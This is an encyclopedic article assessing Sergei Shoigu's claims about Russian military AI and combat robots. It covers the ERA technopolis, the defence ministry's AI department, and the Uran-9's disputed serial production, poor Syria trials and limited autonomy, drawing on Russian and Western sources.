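# Sergei Shoigu's statements on military AI and combat robots in Russia

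## Shoigu's career and the military AI institutions created under him

Sergei Shoigu (born 1955) is a Russian politician who served as minister of defence from November 2012 to May 2024 and has since been secretary of the Security Council, which advises Russia's president on national security. While he was minister, the armed forces tested a range of uncrewed armed vehicles, and the ministry opened a research campus on the Black Sea and set up a department for artificial intelligence (AI). His best-known remark on military AI dates from May 2021, when he said that Russia had begun serial production of combat robots able to fight on their own. An outsider could easily misjudge that remark without knowing what a Russian defence minister controls and what the official terms mean.

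### His posts and what they let him decide

Shoigu trained as a construction engineer but made his career in disaster relief. From 1991 to 2012 he ran Russia's rescue service, which became the Ministry of Emergency Situations in 1994. He oversaw rescue teams, later the fire service too, and the equipment they bought, but had no say over the army's weapons. After half a year as governor of the Moscow region, he became defence minister in November 2012, replacing Anatoly Serdyukov, whom President Vladimir Putin had dismissed.

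A Russian defence minister approves the ministry's research plans and can order new equipment into service, and his ministry buys weapons from industry. But the president is commander-in-chief and has the last word on the state armament programme, the long-term plan for weapons purchases. Shoigu also took over work already under way. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021), a Chatham House study, dates the large-scale modernisation of the forces to 2008, under Serdyukov. The Advanced Research Foundation, a state fund for risky military projects similar to the American agency DARPA, dates from 2012 and answers to the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinates the arms industry. Some of the best-known Russian robots, including the experimental Marker vehicle, came from the foundation rather than Shoigu's ministry.

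In May 2024 Putin made Shoigu secretary of the Security Council and replaced him as defense minister with Andrei Belousov, an economist. The secretary prepares the council's meetings and its advice to the president, but does not command troops or order weapons. The Kremlin's spokesman said at the time that Shoigu would also be Putin's deputy on the Military-Industrial Commission, so he kept some influence over the arms industry.

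### Combat robots, autonomy and serial production

Shoigu usually says "combat robot," which in Russian official usage means an armed vehicle with no crew aboard, whether a person or software controls it. To most listeners, though, the phrase suggests a machine that acts by itself. The neutral term for any crewless land vehicle, armed or not, is uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). The Uran-9, a 12-tonne Russian UGV with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, is a combat robot in the official sense. Russian military writers prefer "robotic complex" (*robototekhnicheskiy kompleks*, or RTK), which covers a set of uncrewed vehicles and the post from which soldiers control them.

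Under remote control, a human operator drives the machine and fires its weapons over a radio or cable link. Autonomy means that the machine carries out a particular function without an operator directing it. A vehicle may therefore find its own way along a road and still need a person to pick every target. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey et al., 2021), a study for an Estonian defence institute, found that Russian planners also think of autonomy by function. They expect awareness of the surroundings, movement and the use of weapons each to develop at its own pace, and they have not said precisely how much autonomy they want in the medium or long term. A claim that a robot is "autonomous" is hard to test unless the speaker names the function.

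The defence scholar Katarzyna Zysk (2023) explains in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* that Russian writers distinguish "automation" from "intellectualisation". Automation covers remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, which Russia has had since Soviet times. Intellectualisation means building in machine learning so that a system can adapt and decide in changing conditions, and Russia is less advanced in this area. An official who speaks of progress in automation may therefore mean a vehicle that a soldier steers with a joystick.

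Serial production is the repeated manufacture of an approved design for delivery to troops. It follows prototypes, trials and often a small batch that soldiers try out. A factory can build several working machines for tests and parades without having started serial production.

### The ERA technopolis

The most visible research institution of Shoigu's term is ERA, a "military innovation technopolis" at Anapa on the Black Sea coast. In September 2017 Putin told the ministry to study the idea, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms* (2018). *Lofty Goals* (Nikolsky, 2018) reports that Shoigu approved the concept on 18 December 2017 and that Putin signed the founding document, Decree No. 364, on 25 June 2018. The 17-hectare site had been a ministry resort. Its planners divided it into a research cluster, an education cluster for soldiers and students, and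 a production cluster for building prototypes.

Shoigu followed the construction closely. He showed Putin a model of the campus in February 2018, travelled regularly to Anapa and set 1 September as the deadline for the first stage. On 18 September he told the ministry's collegium, its governing board, that "a unique, specialized research compound" was already working there, according to Interfax's *Era technopolis to boost development of military systems*. He said that the most experienced military specialists would test new technologies at ERA together with leading defence companies. In Interfax's account, he named no particular weapon.

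Officials planned for 18 laboratories with 800 pieces of advanced equipment, about 1,400 flats and some 2,000 scientists. Around 200 of the scientists were to be young men serving in four "science companies", where conscripts with suitable training do research as their military service. By March 2021 the number of these companies at ERA had grown to eight, Bendett and colleagues report. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre for nuclear physics and other sciences, directs the research overall. Yury Borisov, then a deputy prime minister and previously one of Shoigu's deputies, chaired the council that managed the campus.

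In July 2018 a ministry general listed four areas of work for ERA: control systems and information technology, information security, robotics, and energy and life support. AI was not among them, but ERA opened a dedicated AI laboratory in September 2019, and by 2021 AI was one of 14 priority fields, alongside robotics and machine vision. Andrei Morozov, the deputy head for science, has described AI as a tool used in almost all of ERA's work. The ministry highlighted 2019 research on AI for diagnostic systems, neural networks, machine vision and the autonomous control of drones. Zysk also mentions a search-and-rescue drone with software meant to recognise people who "pose a threat to society". These are mostly components and techniques. ERA's own workshop, the Kulibin centre, makes prototypes and small batches, so even a successful project would need a factory elsewhere for serial production.

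ERA's first chief, Colonel Fyodor Dedus, promised to cut the time for designing and testing a new weapon from ten years to three. Eurasia Daily Monitor was sceptical from the start. It argued that the state would decide in advance what results it wanted and would own every invention, so researchers would have neither the freedom to pursue unexpected results nor the prospect of profit. Good ideas could also fail for lack of state money, since ERA had no plan to commercialise its research. The article likened the campus to a comfortable version of Stalin's *sharashkas*, the prison laboratories of the 1930s and 1940s. It was written before the campus opened, so its forecast was based on how ERA was organised rather than on anything it had produced. Three years later, the Chatham House study left open how much ERA had achieved. It asked whether the government had learned from Skolkovo, the civilian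 "Russian Silicon Valley" founded in 2009, whose results it called less than impressive.

As of 2026, no outside analyst appears to have published a count of what ERA has delivered to troops, and later accounts come from officials and the Russian press. In June 2024, a month after Shoigu left the ministry, an exhibition at Anapa showed weapons from small firms and volunteer designers. The Russian news site www1.ru, in *«Время на доработку — считанные дни»* (2024), described ERA as a "single window" whose specialists were finishing the promising designs. If that is accurate, the campus had by then taken on a more modest job than the 2018 plans set out, quickly improving other people's designs for a war already under way.

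### From the 2018 conference to the AI department

The ministry's organised work on AI began publicly with a conference in March 2018, held with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences. Shoigu asked civilian and military designers to join forces on AI to "counter possible threats" to Russia's technological and economic security, as quoted by the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington research institute.

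Officials then published ten recommendations, which Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, sets out one by one. Several were for the defence ministry to carry out, alone or with partners:

- a laboratory for AI software at ERA;
- war games to find out how AI would change fighting at every level, from the small unit to the whole theatre;
- continuous study of AI research abroad;
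- an AI conference every year.

Others concerned a consortium for AI and big data, a state system for training specialists, a national AI centre, and a procedure for checking "intellectual technologies" against set requirements. Bendett reads the plan as an attempt to compete through better organisation with rivals whom Russia could not outspend. He also notes that it included no concrete way to bring in private companies and was not yet an official roadmap. Some of the plan went ahead. The ERA laboratory opened the next year, and a national AI centre followed in September 2022, though under the government and not Shoigu's ministry.

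Two officials, neither of them Shoigu, announced the ministry's AI department at different times. On 31 May 2021 Mikhail Osyko, a member of the Military-Industrial Commission, told a conference in Sevastopol that the ministry had decided to create the department, with its own budget, and that the work should be complete by 1 December. According to the state news agency TASS, he argued that the ministry would become a paying customer for AI and so drive its practical use, "something that is missing today". *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (Buchaniec, 2022) reports that on 17 August 2022 Alexander Osadchuk, head of the ministry's innovation directorate, said that the department now existed. Zysk gives 2021 as the year of its creation. The ministry probably set it up on paper around the end of 2021 and presented it to the public the following summer. Osyko spoke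 within days of Shoigu's claim about combat robots, and his remarks are awkward for that claim because an official who worked on arms policy was saying that the practical application of military AI still needed a push.

Osadchuk tasked the department with speeding up the use of AI in new weapons and equipment. Its head, Vasily Yelistratov, said his staff would keep a database of useful AI technologies, assess them and recommend some to the defence industry, and that projects that passed would go to ERA for tests. He also said, in TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022), that the department was getting "all the necessary information" from the troops in Ukraine to make weapons "more efficient and smarter", but he gave no example. In June 2023, two years after Osyko's announcement, the department was still discussing rules for AI and the training of specialists,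 at a meeting with representatives of more than thirty companies, research bodies and military commands. According to the Russian site iis.ru (2023), they also talked about the need to develop a Russian system to help commanders make decisions.

Shoigu said little in public about the department, but he did speak about AI. In 2021 he told military leaders that AI must go into "weapons that determine the future appearance of the armed forces", as quoted in The Defense Post's *Russia Increasing Focus on AI to Create Advanced Weapons for Troops*. On 10 January 2023 he said he wanted to improve command and communications by making active use of AI, according to TASS's *Control, communications system of Russian Armed Forces to be enhanced with AI* (2023). Both were instructions to the ministry, and they fit its description in Bendett's *Russian military debates AI development and use* (2023) as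 regarding AI mainly as an aid to decisions and a way of managing uncrewed systems, with a human in the loop. Belousov similarly asked for "particular attention" to military AI in December 2025, as reported in TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025).

### National strategy and the robotics programmes

These bodies worked within a national AI policy written by others. Russia's first AI strategy, which runs to 2030, took effect on 10 October 2019 with Presidential Decree No. 490, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019) ("On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation"). The state-owned bank Sberbank played a leading part in drafting the strategy. It deals mostly with the civilian economy, covering research, computing infrastructure, education and law. It acknowledges that Russia trails the United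 States and China, and it defines AI broadly, as technology that can imitate human thinking and match or beat people at intellectual tasks. In February 2024, three months before Shoigu left the ministry, Putin revised the strategy by another decree that, among other changes, took account of large generative models. A code of ethics for AI followed in 2021, but it applies only to civilian uses. At the United Nations, Russia has opposed any binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

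Military robotics has its own, older policy documents. In 2014, Shoigu's second year as minister, Russia adopted two concepts, one for the development and combat use of robotic complexes up to 2025 and one for the use of military robots up to 2030. The ministry also runs a centre for testing robots. In March 2017 an unnamed source on the board of the Military-Industrial Commission said that the next armament programme would prioritise "serial purchases" and serial production of AI weapons, according to TASS's *Russia's new state armament program may focus on autonomous weapons* (2017). The language of Shoigu's 2021 claim was thus already in official use four years earlier to describe a goal. In July 2022 the government adopted a concept for AI weapons, but the document appears to be secret.

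A ministry directorate for innovation, set up in February 2013, was responsible for coordinating this work. Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, then its head, complained in 2014 that industry had built a large number of robotic systems without asking what the armed services needed, and Bendett and colleagues conclude that the products were largely useless. Major-General Andrey Goncharov, a later head, said that the directorate had since established contact with the military commands and was sending its own staff to exercises and trials. In 2019 a ministry commission examined 120 projects and approved 42, and by 2020 the directorate was dealing with more than 1,200 organisations. These are the ministry's own figures, and they do not show how many machines reached military units.

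### Money, chips and people

Outside analysts agree that Russia's ambitions in military AI exceeded its means. They disagree somewhat about the reason. The size of the military AI budget is secret, so the evidence on money comes from neighbouring programmes. The Advanced Research Foundation had 3.4 billion roubles in 2018, roughly $55 million at the time, while DARPA received about $3.8 billion in 2022. Zysk traces a steep fall in civilian funding as well:

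| Plan | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI project, four years | 124.8 billion roubles | 27.7 billion roubles (2020) |
| State spending in the AI roadmap | 56.8 billion roubles over four years (2019) | about 24.6 billion roubles over seven years (2022) |
| Expected Russian market for AI technology | 160 billion roubles (2019) | 14 billion roubles (2022) |

The cut in the roadmap's funding is larger than it looks, because the annual amount falls from about 14 billion roubles to about 3.5 billion. Leonid Gokhberg, a Moscow economist who studies innovation, puts less weight on such sums. He thinks Russian innovation has stagnated mainly because institutions use their money badly, in a poor business climate and under poor regulation. Presnukhin's unwanted robots are an example of this.

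Electronics are the harder limit. In 2021, Bendett and colleagues described Russia's microelectronics industry as nascent and said its civilian technology sector relied heavily on semiconductor equipment from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Sanctions had slowed some military projects since 2014. They tightened considerably after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Nvidia, whose processors are widely used for AI, suspended sales in Russia. The Ministry of Digital Development replied in January 2023 that sanctions had not hindered Russian AI companies, because anyone can download most algorithms. That is a fair point about software, but it leaves out the chips the software runs on, and Zysk judges the real situation "rather bleak". Yelistratov, speaking for the defence ministry, hoped that the domestic arms industry would supply what Russia could no longer buy abroad.

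Russia was short of skilled people before the war. American researchers published 58 times as many papers on machine learning as Russian ones between 2010 and 2018. In a 2019 poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 53% of Russians aged 18 to 24 said they would like to emigrate for good. The defence ministry responded mainly with the science companies at ERA and elsewhere, and many of their conscripts stay on at military institutes after their service. According to the Chatham House study, this is useful but too small to fix the wider problems with education, corruption and bureaucracy.

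Osyko promised in 2021 that the ministry's AI department would have its own funding. Defense News reported a dedicated budget line for AI in August 2024, after Shoigu's departure, but officials had not yet said how much it would be (*Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push*, 2024).

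## Shoigu's claim that combat robots were in serial production

In 2018 Shoigu hoped that Russia would soon begin serial production of combat robots, and by 2021 he said that it was under way. He rarely named a model, but the Uran-9, which was then close to the end of its trials, best fits his remarks.

### The hope of March 2018

On 15 March 2018, someone at a public forum in Moscow asked Shoigu whether remote-controlled vehicles might soon do the fighting, with people only operating and coordinating them. He replied that this was already happening. TASS's *Combat robots for Russian troops to go into serial production this year* (2018) quotes him as saying that state and field trials of combat robots were "nearing completion". He added, "I hope that already this year we will start serial production." He said that mine-clearing robots, however, were "already serial-produced".

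The mine-clearing machine was almost certainly the Uran-6, which has no weapons. It comes from the same factory as the Uran-9, the 766th Production and Technological Enterprise (766 UPTK) at Nakhabino, outside Moscow, and has a much longer working record. Two Uran-6s cleared more than 80,000 square metres of farmland in Chechnya and Ingushetia in 2014, according to *«Железные пехотинцы»* ("Iron Infantrymen"), a 2026 article in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Army engineers then used the Uran-6 in Syria, in Palmyra, Aleppo and Deir ez-Zor. This record is good evidence that Russia could build and field a crewless vehicle, but it doesn't show whether an armed one was in production.

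The armed robots were at various stages of development in March 2018. Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018) lists several of them. A ministry colonel said that troops would receive the Nerekhta, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun. The arms maker Kalashnikov said that its seven-tonne Soratnik would not go into serial production. The ministry's television channel, Zvezda, had reported in spring 2017 that tests of the Uran-9 were in their final stages, but they were still going on a year later. Bendett (2018), in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*, saw "little concrete evidence" of when any of these machines would enter service. He added that a ministry general, Alexander Mironov, had just promised to finish the official tests of the Uran-9 that year.

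The army accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019. Acceptance normally comes before full production, so Shoigu's date had probably slipped by at least a year.

### The first robotic unit

On 9 April 2021 Shoigu visited Nakhabino to check whether 766 UPTK was meeting its orders under the defence procurement plan. There, General Vasily Tonkoshurov, chief of the main staff of the Ground Forces, told him that the army would form its first unit with strike robots. The ministry published the news, and TASS's *Russian Army to set up first military unit armed with strike robots* gives the planned size as "five Uran-9 robotic systems or 20 combat vehicles". Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Forming First Robotic Military Units* explains that each system consists of four robots and a control post mounted on a KamAZ lorry.

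Until then the army had used the Uran-9 only as a separate system. To work out how a whole unit should fight with it, the ministry was setting up an "experimental unit" at one of its research centres, which would later train operators for ordinary units. "Experimental" referred to tactics and organisation and does not imply that the vehicles were prototypes, but it suggests that regular combat units had not yet received theirs.

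Shoigu spoke more generally. "Deliveries commenced," he told the officers in the hangar, as quoted by Karnozov in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, and new research had begun at the same time. Karnozov summarized this as the start of serial production, six weeks before the statement that made headlines. But the hangar also held the Uran-6 and the Uran-14, a firefighting robot, and it is unclear from Karnozov's quotations which of the three the factory was delivering. In TASS's *Russia's top brass to continue work on expanding family of combat robots*, Shoigu listed future needs that were not especially warlike, including heavy mine-clearing robots, reconnaissance systems, robots to detect radiation and chemicals, and vehicles for use on and under water.

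Eurasia Daily Monitor called the unit a step forward but cautioned that it was not a breakthrough. Trees, buildings and bad weather could interrupt the radio link to the vehicles, and an enemy could jam it. The article also described most of Russia's other armed ground robots, including the Nerekhta and the Soratnik, as experimental models still in development. If that is right, the Uran-9 was the only armed model that could plausibly have been in serial production that spring. Vadim Kozyulin, a professor at the Russian Academy of Military Sciences, said in the same article that "the search for optimal models is underway", though he took the new unit as a sign that the search was nearing its end.

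### The statement of 21 May 2021

Shoigu made his best-known claim on 21 May 2021, in a lecture at New Knowledge, a three-day series of educational events held in several Russian cities. "The serial production of combat robots has begun," he said, in the TASS translation quoted by the Georgian business site bm.ge. He said the robots were no longer just experimental and were fit for science-fiction films, "as they are capable of fighting on their own". He added that large-scale work was under way on "tomorrow's weapons".

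Other outlets worded the remark differently. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak (2021) carried a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu. The Russian state broadcaster RT published its own English version in *'Weapons of the future'* (2021), and the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi published another.

| Report | Production | What the robots can do |
|---|---|---|
| TASS, quoted by bm.ge | "serial production", in Shoigu's quoted words | "capable of fighting on their own" |
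| Anadolu, in Yeni Şafak | "mass production", in the reporter's words | "able to fight autonomously" |
| RT | "mass production", in the reporter's words | "can fight on their own" |
| Al Jundi | "industrial production", in the reporter's words | "able to fight independently" |

The most misleading change is from "serial" to "mass." Russian engineers distinguish serial production from mass production and count small batches as serial if the factory repeats them, so a plant that builds a dozen vehicles at a time can be in serial production. Mass production means continuous output in large numbers, which Shoigu does not claim in TASS's version of the lecture.

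The reports also differ, though less, on the second half of the sentence. TASS and RT give the robots' ability to fight as the reason for comparing them with film robots ("as", "since"). In Anadolu's version, Shoigu says such robots can be shown in films "when they are able to fight autonomously", which leaves some doubt about whether he was describing machines Russia already had.

Two of the outlets also added artificial intelligence to the claim. RT wrote that by "the weapons of the future" Shoigu meant "war robots equipped with artificial intelligence", which could reportedly assess a combat situation independently. None of this is in the passages that RT quotes from him. RT acknowledged that he "did not name any specific weapons systems" and offered the Uran-9 and the Uran-6 as examples, although the Uran-6 clears mines. Al Jundi opened with robots that have AI and fight "without human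 intervention", but this is also not in its quotations from Shoigu. It also turned the single unit planned in April into several units of 20 robots each.

### From "dozens" of robots to Zapad-2021

Shoigu returned to the subject several times that year. On 6 August he told workers at the Krasmash plant in Krasnoyarsk that the ministry had "set up a robotics center" because combat robots, once seen only in films, were now "a new reality". Interfax's *Drones, combat robots evolve into serious weapon* gives the day as a Friday, and 2021 was the only year he was minister when 6 August fell on a Friday. He spoke mainly about training, mentioning more than 300 new programmes for robotics specialists, and gave no production figures.

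Shoigu came closest to saying how many robots there were on 26 August, at the ministry's annual arms fair. He said that mine-clearing robots had come first, with strike robots in development at the same time. TASS's *Strike robots to participate in Zapad-2021 Russia-Belarus joint strategic drills* (2021) quotes him as saying that the work had reached "industrial production" and that there were already "dozens of combat strike robots". He said their weapons had a range of up to 5 km. That range suggests he meant the Uran-9, which Interfax had credited in 2018 with hitting targets at up to 5,000 metres by day and 3,000 at night. The Nerekhta's machine gun and grenade launcher have a much shorter range.

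Zapad-2021, a large joint exercise with Belarus, took place the following month. The ministry announced on 13 September that the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta had for the first time operated within the combat formations of ordinary army units, at the Mulino range east of Moscow. The ministry said the Uran-9s fired missiles, flamethrowers, cannon and machine guns at targets 3 to 5 km away, according to Kommersant's *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* (2021) ("Russian military uses Uran-9 and Nerekhta robots in exercises for the first time"). That distance must apply to the longest-range weapons, since an infantry flamethrower falls far short of 3 km. The robots also covered motorised infantry as it changed position, and the Nerekhtas scouted and gave fire support.

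Shoigu made a broader claim when he reviewed the exercise on 6 October, saying that attack robots were among the new weapons used for the first time, according to TASS's *Attack robots were used during Zapad-2021 exercise first time* (2021). His examples included the Platforma-M, a smaller tracked robot that he described as remote-controlled and that had been used in a mock urban battle near Kaliningrad. But Russia had already tested the Platforma-M in the previous Zapad exercise, in 2017, as Bendett wrote at the time, and military police of the Pacific Fleet had used it in a counter-terrorism drill in 2016. The robot was therefore not new to exercises, though it may have been new to that range or task.

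By December he was wording the claim more carefully. According to TASS's *Russia employed combat strike robots on large scale in Zapad strategic drills*, he told the ministry's board that "serial-built strike robotic systems" had worked in combat formations "on a large scale for the first time". The earlier trials do not contradict this version, because it is limited to serial-built machines, combat formations and large-scale use. The reports do not give the number of robots that took part. Kommersant put the whole exercise at about 200,000 troops and up to 760 pieces of military equipment, so even the full planned unit of 20 Uran-9s would have been a small part of it.

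### Whether the numbers amount to serial production

The ministry appears never to have published a contract or a delivery total for the Uran-9. The only specific figure is the 20 vehicles intended for the planned unit, which was still only a plan in April 2021. Shoigu's "dozens" came four months later. TASS was probably translating *desyatki*, literally "tens", which could just about describe 20 vehicles. The two figures are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other, because "dozens" may also have included trial vehicles, Nerekhtas or Platforma-Ms.

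Shoigu's claim is defensible. By May 2021 the army had approved the Uran-9, and the factory that built it was working to a state procurement plan. Twenty vehicles for a single unit are more than trials and parades require, and Uran-9s appeared at Mulino in September. These facts fit the definition of serial production, which sets no minimum quantity.

The argument against Shoigu's claim is that it would have misled a general audience. Speaking at a public educational event, he gave no indication that the known plan covered only one unit, whose tactics the army had yet to work out. He also referred to "combat robots" in general, although only one armed model seems to have reached serial production. His record on dates also weakens his credibility, since he had hoped for the same milestone in 2018.

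766 UPTK was probably building the Uran-9 in small batches by the middle of 2021. "Serial production" was a defensible but generous description of that work, and foreign headlines were wrong to call it "mass production". The published evidence is far from conclusive, though, because nearly all of it comes from the ministry that ordered the robots.

In October 2026, a Rossiyskaya Gazeta article, *Первые боевые роботы, прошедшие госиспытания, выходят на передовую* ("First combat robots to pass state trials head for the front line"), described the Nerekhta-E, a remotely controlled export model, as the first Russian ground combat robot to complete the full cycle of state trials. If so, the Uran-9 had not completed them when the army accepted it, or when Shoigu announced serial production two years later. The article promotes a product that Russia's state arms exporter is trying to sell abroad,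 so "first" may be just advertising. Still, it is odd that the government's own newspaper would print this if Russia already had a serial-built combat robot in 2021.

### The Uran-9 after 2021

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the army an obvious use for any combat robots it had, but the Uran-9 does not seem to have taken part. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, reports "no verified combat use" of it in Ukraine and no public export contract, even though officers from Myanmar had watched demonstrations over several years. The article appeared on United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet with an interest in making Russian weapons look bad, and relies largely on the military news site Defence Blog. According to its headline, the vehicle broke down "before seeing combat", but the text mentions combat trials in Syria, where the Uran-9 performed poorly.

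The narrower finding is more credible. Both armies and many amateur analysts film and catalogue equipment in this war, and a 12-tonne robot with a cannon would be hard to miss. The lack of sightings is therefore strong evidence that Russia had no sizeable force of these robots ready to fight, though some units may have received vehicles that the army kept at training grounds or judged too vulnerable to send into combat.

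Kohanets adds that Russian units turned to improvised robots from small workshops, and the Russian account is similar. In April 2025 Shoigu's successor, Andrei Belousov, said that industry and volunteer organisations had together delivered "several hundred" ground robots in 2024, and promised significantly more in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). The 2024 total is perhaps ten times the number Shoigu claimed in 2021, but it includes machines built by volunteers, and TASS does not say how many carried weapons.

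Ground robots at the front are now used mostly for transport. Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote in October 2026 that serially produced machines go out under fire every day and carry out up to 90% of supply tasks on some stretches of the front. Russian ground robots were clearly in serial production by then, but they were a different kind of vehicle from the one in Shoigu's lecture.

Heavier armed robots still lagged behind. On 20 October 2026 a deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, told Zvezda that crewless tank units "should appear" in the army and that troops had just tried out the idea at a range, RT's Russian service reported. A tank unit is more ambitious than the unit announced in April 2021, so the two announcements do not strictly conflict. Yevkurov did not mention the earlier unit in the remarks reported by Petrov (2026) in *Новости СВО за 21 октября* ("News of the special military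 operation for 21 October"). He conceded that crewless systems still worked more slowly than soldiers but said that they saved lives. He listed evacuating the wounded, laying and clearing mines, and reconnaissance as tasks for ground robots in Ukraine, but not fire support, the main purpose of the Uran-9.

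## Whether the robots could fight on their own

Shoigu did not explain what he meant in May 2021 when he said that the robots could fight on their own. The phrase has at least four possible meanings:

- nobody rides in the vehicle;
- the vehicle drives without an operator steering it;
- software finds the targets, without a person searching for them on a screen;
- the machine opens fire without a human decision.

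The Uran-9, probably the only armed model in production at the time, clearly meets only the first of these. Another robot, the Marker, went further in tests but was still a research vehicle.

Russian military writers have defined "robot" in different ways, so the word does not settle what he meant. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army, collects definitions from several decades of Russian military writing. One from 2017 covers machines that act "either autonomously or with an operator at a control panel", which fits the Uran-9. Another, from the journal *Military Thought* in 2019, requires artificial intelligence and a system that "functions independently of a human being", which the Uran-9 would probably not meet.

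### How soldiers operate the Uran-9

Operators direct up to four Uran-9s by radio from a control post on a lorry. According to Bendett's *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018), the designers intended the Uran-9 to work up to 3 km from its operator, or up to 6 km when several vehicles worked as a team. The 2021 Chatham House study put the limit at 4 km. Bendett wrote that such machines "must be operated remotely", although Russian designers were working on electronics to make the Uran-9 more autonomous.

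The Uran-9 has cameras and a thermal sight, and its operators search for targets on screens in the control post. One of them then fires the cannon, machine gun or missiles. Thomas reports that two Russian military analysts, P. A. Dulnev and V. V. Korablin, discussed the Uran-9 and other armed robots in a 2019 article and wrote that, at that time, only a human using remote control was allowed to decide to open fire.

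Russian engineers wanted software to do more of this work. A group-control system called Unikum could direct ten robots at once, give each a role, send it to a good position and search for targets, but it left the attack to an operator. Thomas concluded in February 2021, three months before Shoigu's lecture, that full autonomy "appears to be a goal but not a current capability". There is no sign that the army had a secret, more advanced version of the Uran-9, though it could have. Shoigu called the smaller Platforma-M remote-controlled in October 2021.

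### The Syria trials

The army tested the Uran-9 in Syria before accepting it, and the results show how much the vehicle depended on its operators. A. P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the results at a conference at the naval academy in St Petersburg on 3–6 April 2018, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*.

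| Part of the system | What Anisimov reported |
|---|---|
| Radio control | Average range of 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings; 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half |
| 30 mm cannon | Six delays and one complete failure; accurate fire impossible on the move because nothing stabilised the weapons and sights |
| Missiles | Eight faults in the launch circuits |
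| Sensors | No identification of targets beyond 2 km; false signals from the ground and the air |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs, which needed frequent repairs in the field |

Some reports got the range wrong. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) gives it as 33 to 54 metres around "high-rise buildings", but the true distance was about ten times greater and the buildings were not high-rises. Bendett has the correct figures and calculates that the Uran-9 lost up to nine-tenths of its intended 3 km range. That comparison may be a little unfair, because buildings block radio signals and the 3 km figure was probably for open ground, but Russia had designed the vehicle partly for fighting in towns.

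The losses of control bear most directly on Shoigu's claim. A robot that could fight on its own could have continued when the link failed, but Anisimov counted each interruption as a fault. His published figures omit the hours driven, so they don't show how often an operator could expect to lose control of the vehicle.

Anisimov also listed low autonomy among the main problems of ground robots in general, along with short communication range and difficulty in telling friend from foe. He warned that an operator at a safe distance might not understand what was happening around the vehicle in time to respond. He expected such machines to be unable to take part effectively in ordinary combat for the next 10 to 15 years. Until then, he would use them for one-off attacks on fixed and fortified positions, with other troops alongside and repair crews close by.

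Anisimov's forecast did not rule out the serial production that Shoigu had hoped for less than three weeks earlier, since Russia could still produce the weapon even if it was not very useful. But the forecast came from inside Shoigu's own ministry, which had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian weapon. The Chatham House study describes the trials as taking place in a "near-combat setting". If so, the Uran-9 failed in easier conditions than a full battle.

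An arms industry source gave a different account in September 2018, telling the defence publisher Jane's that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment". Task & Purpose, an American military news site, quoted the remark and flatly rejected it. Jane's also reported that the manufacturer, Kalashnikov, was improving the vehicle's range, response time and data bandwidth. The quoted remark included no figures to compare with Anisimov's, and the improvements addressed several of the faults he had described.

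The upgrades may well have worked, since the firing distances the ministry reported from Zapad-2021 were far beyond the 2 km within which the sensors could identify anything in Syria. But a longer range and a faster link improve the vehicle's remote control without enabling it to choose a target.

Shoigu came closest to commenting on the Uran-9's trials in Syria on 26 August 2021, at the ministry's annual arms fair. TASS reported him as saying that, thanks to the fair, all the problems with weapons uncovered in Syria had been "rooted out". He was talking about armaments in general, and his example was army aviation, whose aircraft had been flying within reach of mobile air defences until specialists dealt with their altitude and range. He then turned to combat drones, which Russia had lacked at the start of the campaign. He did not connect his separate remark about "dozens" of strike robots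 with Syria. Read literally, "all" would include the Uran-9, but nothing he said suggests he had its trials in mind.

### The Marker robot

The Marker came closer to what Shoigu described. The Advanced Research Foundation developed it with Android Technics. In June 2020 Oleg Martyanov, the head of the foundation's robotics centre, described its firing tests in TASS's *Russia to conduct final tests on Marker combat robot in 2021* (2020). He said it could hit flying discs with a Kalashnikov machine gun "many times faster than people do". In another test, the robot faced 15 to 20 targets with signs showing whether each was armed or unarmed, soldier or civilian. It was supposed to fire only at those that posed a direct threat.

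TASS wrote that the Marker was "capable of distinguishing" civilians from military personnel. Martyanov himself claimed less. He said, "We are teaching the Marker to determine the difference," and gave no error rate. Telling targets apart at a firing range is much easier than judging whether a person in a ruined street is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

It is unclear whether a person approved each shot in these tests. TASS mentioned an operator who could "adjust the robot's actions", so somebody was at least supervising. The Marker seems to have had some ability to find targets with software, and the foundation was using it to work on fully autonomous driving, according to Chatham House.

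The Marker, however, was a test bed. Martyanov planned to finish the tests in 2021 and then give the results to the ministry. The developers saw the Marker as a kit from which others could later build combat models. According to the Chatham House study, military experts were unsure which machine Shoigu had meant in his lecture. The stronger readings of his claim are true only if the Uran-9 had the Marker's abilities or the Marker was already in production, and there is no good evidence for either.

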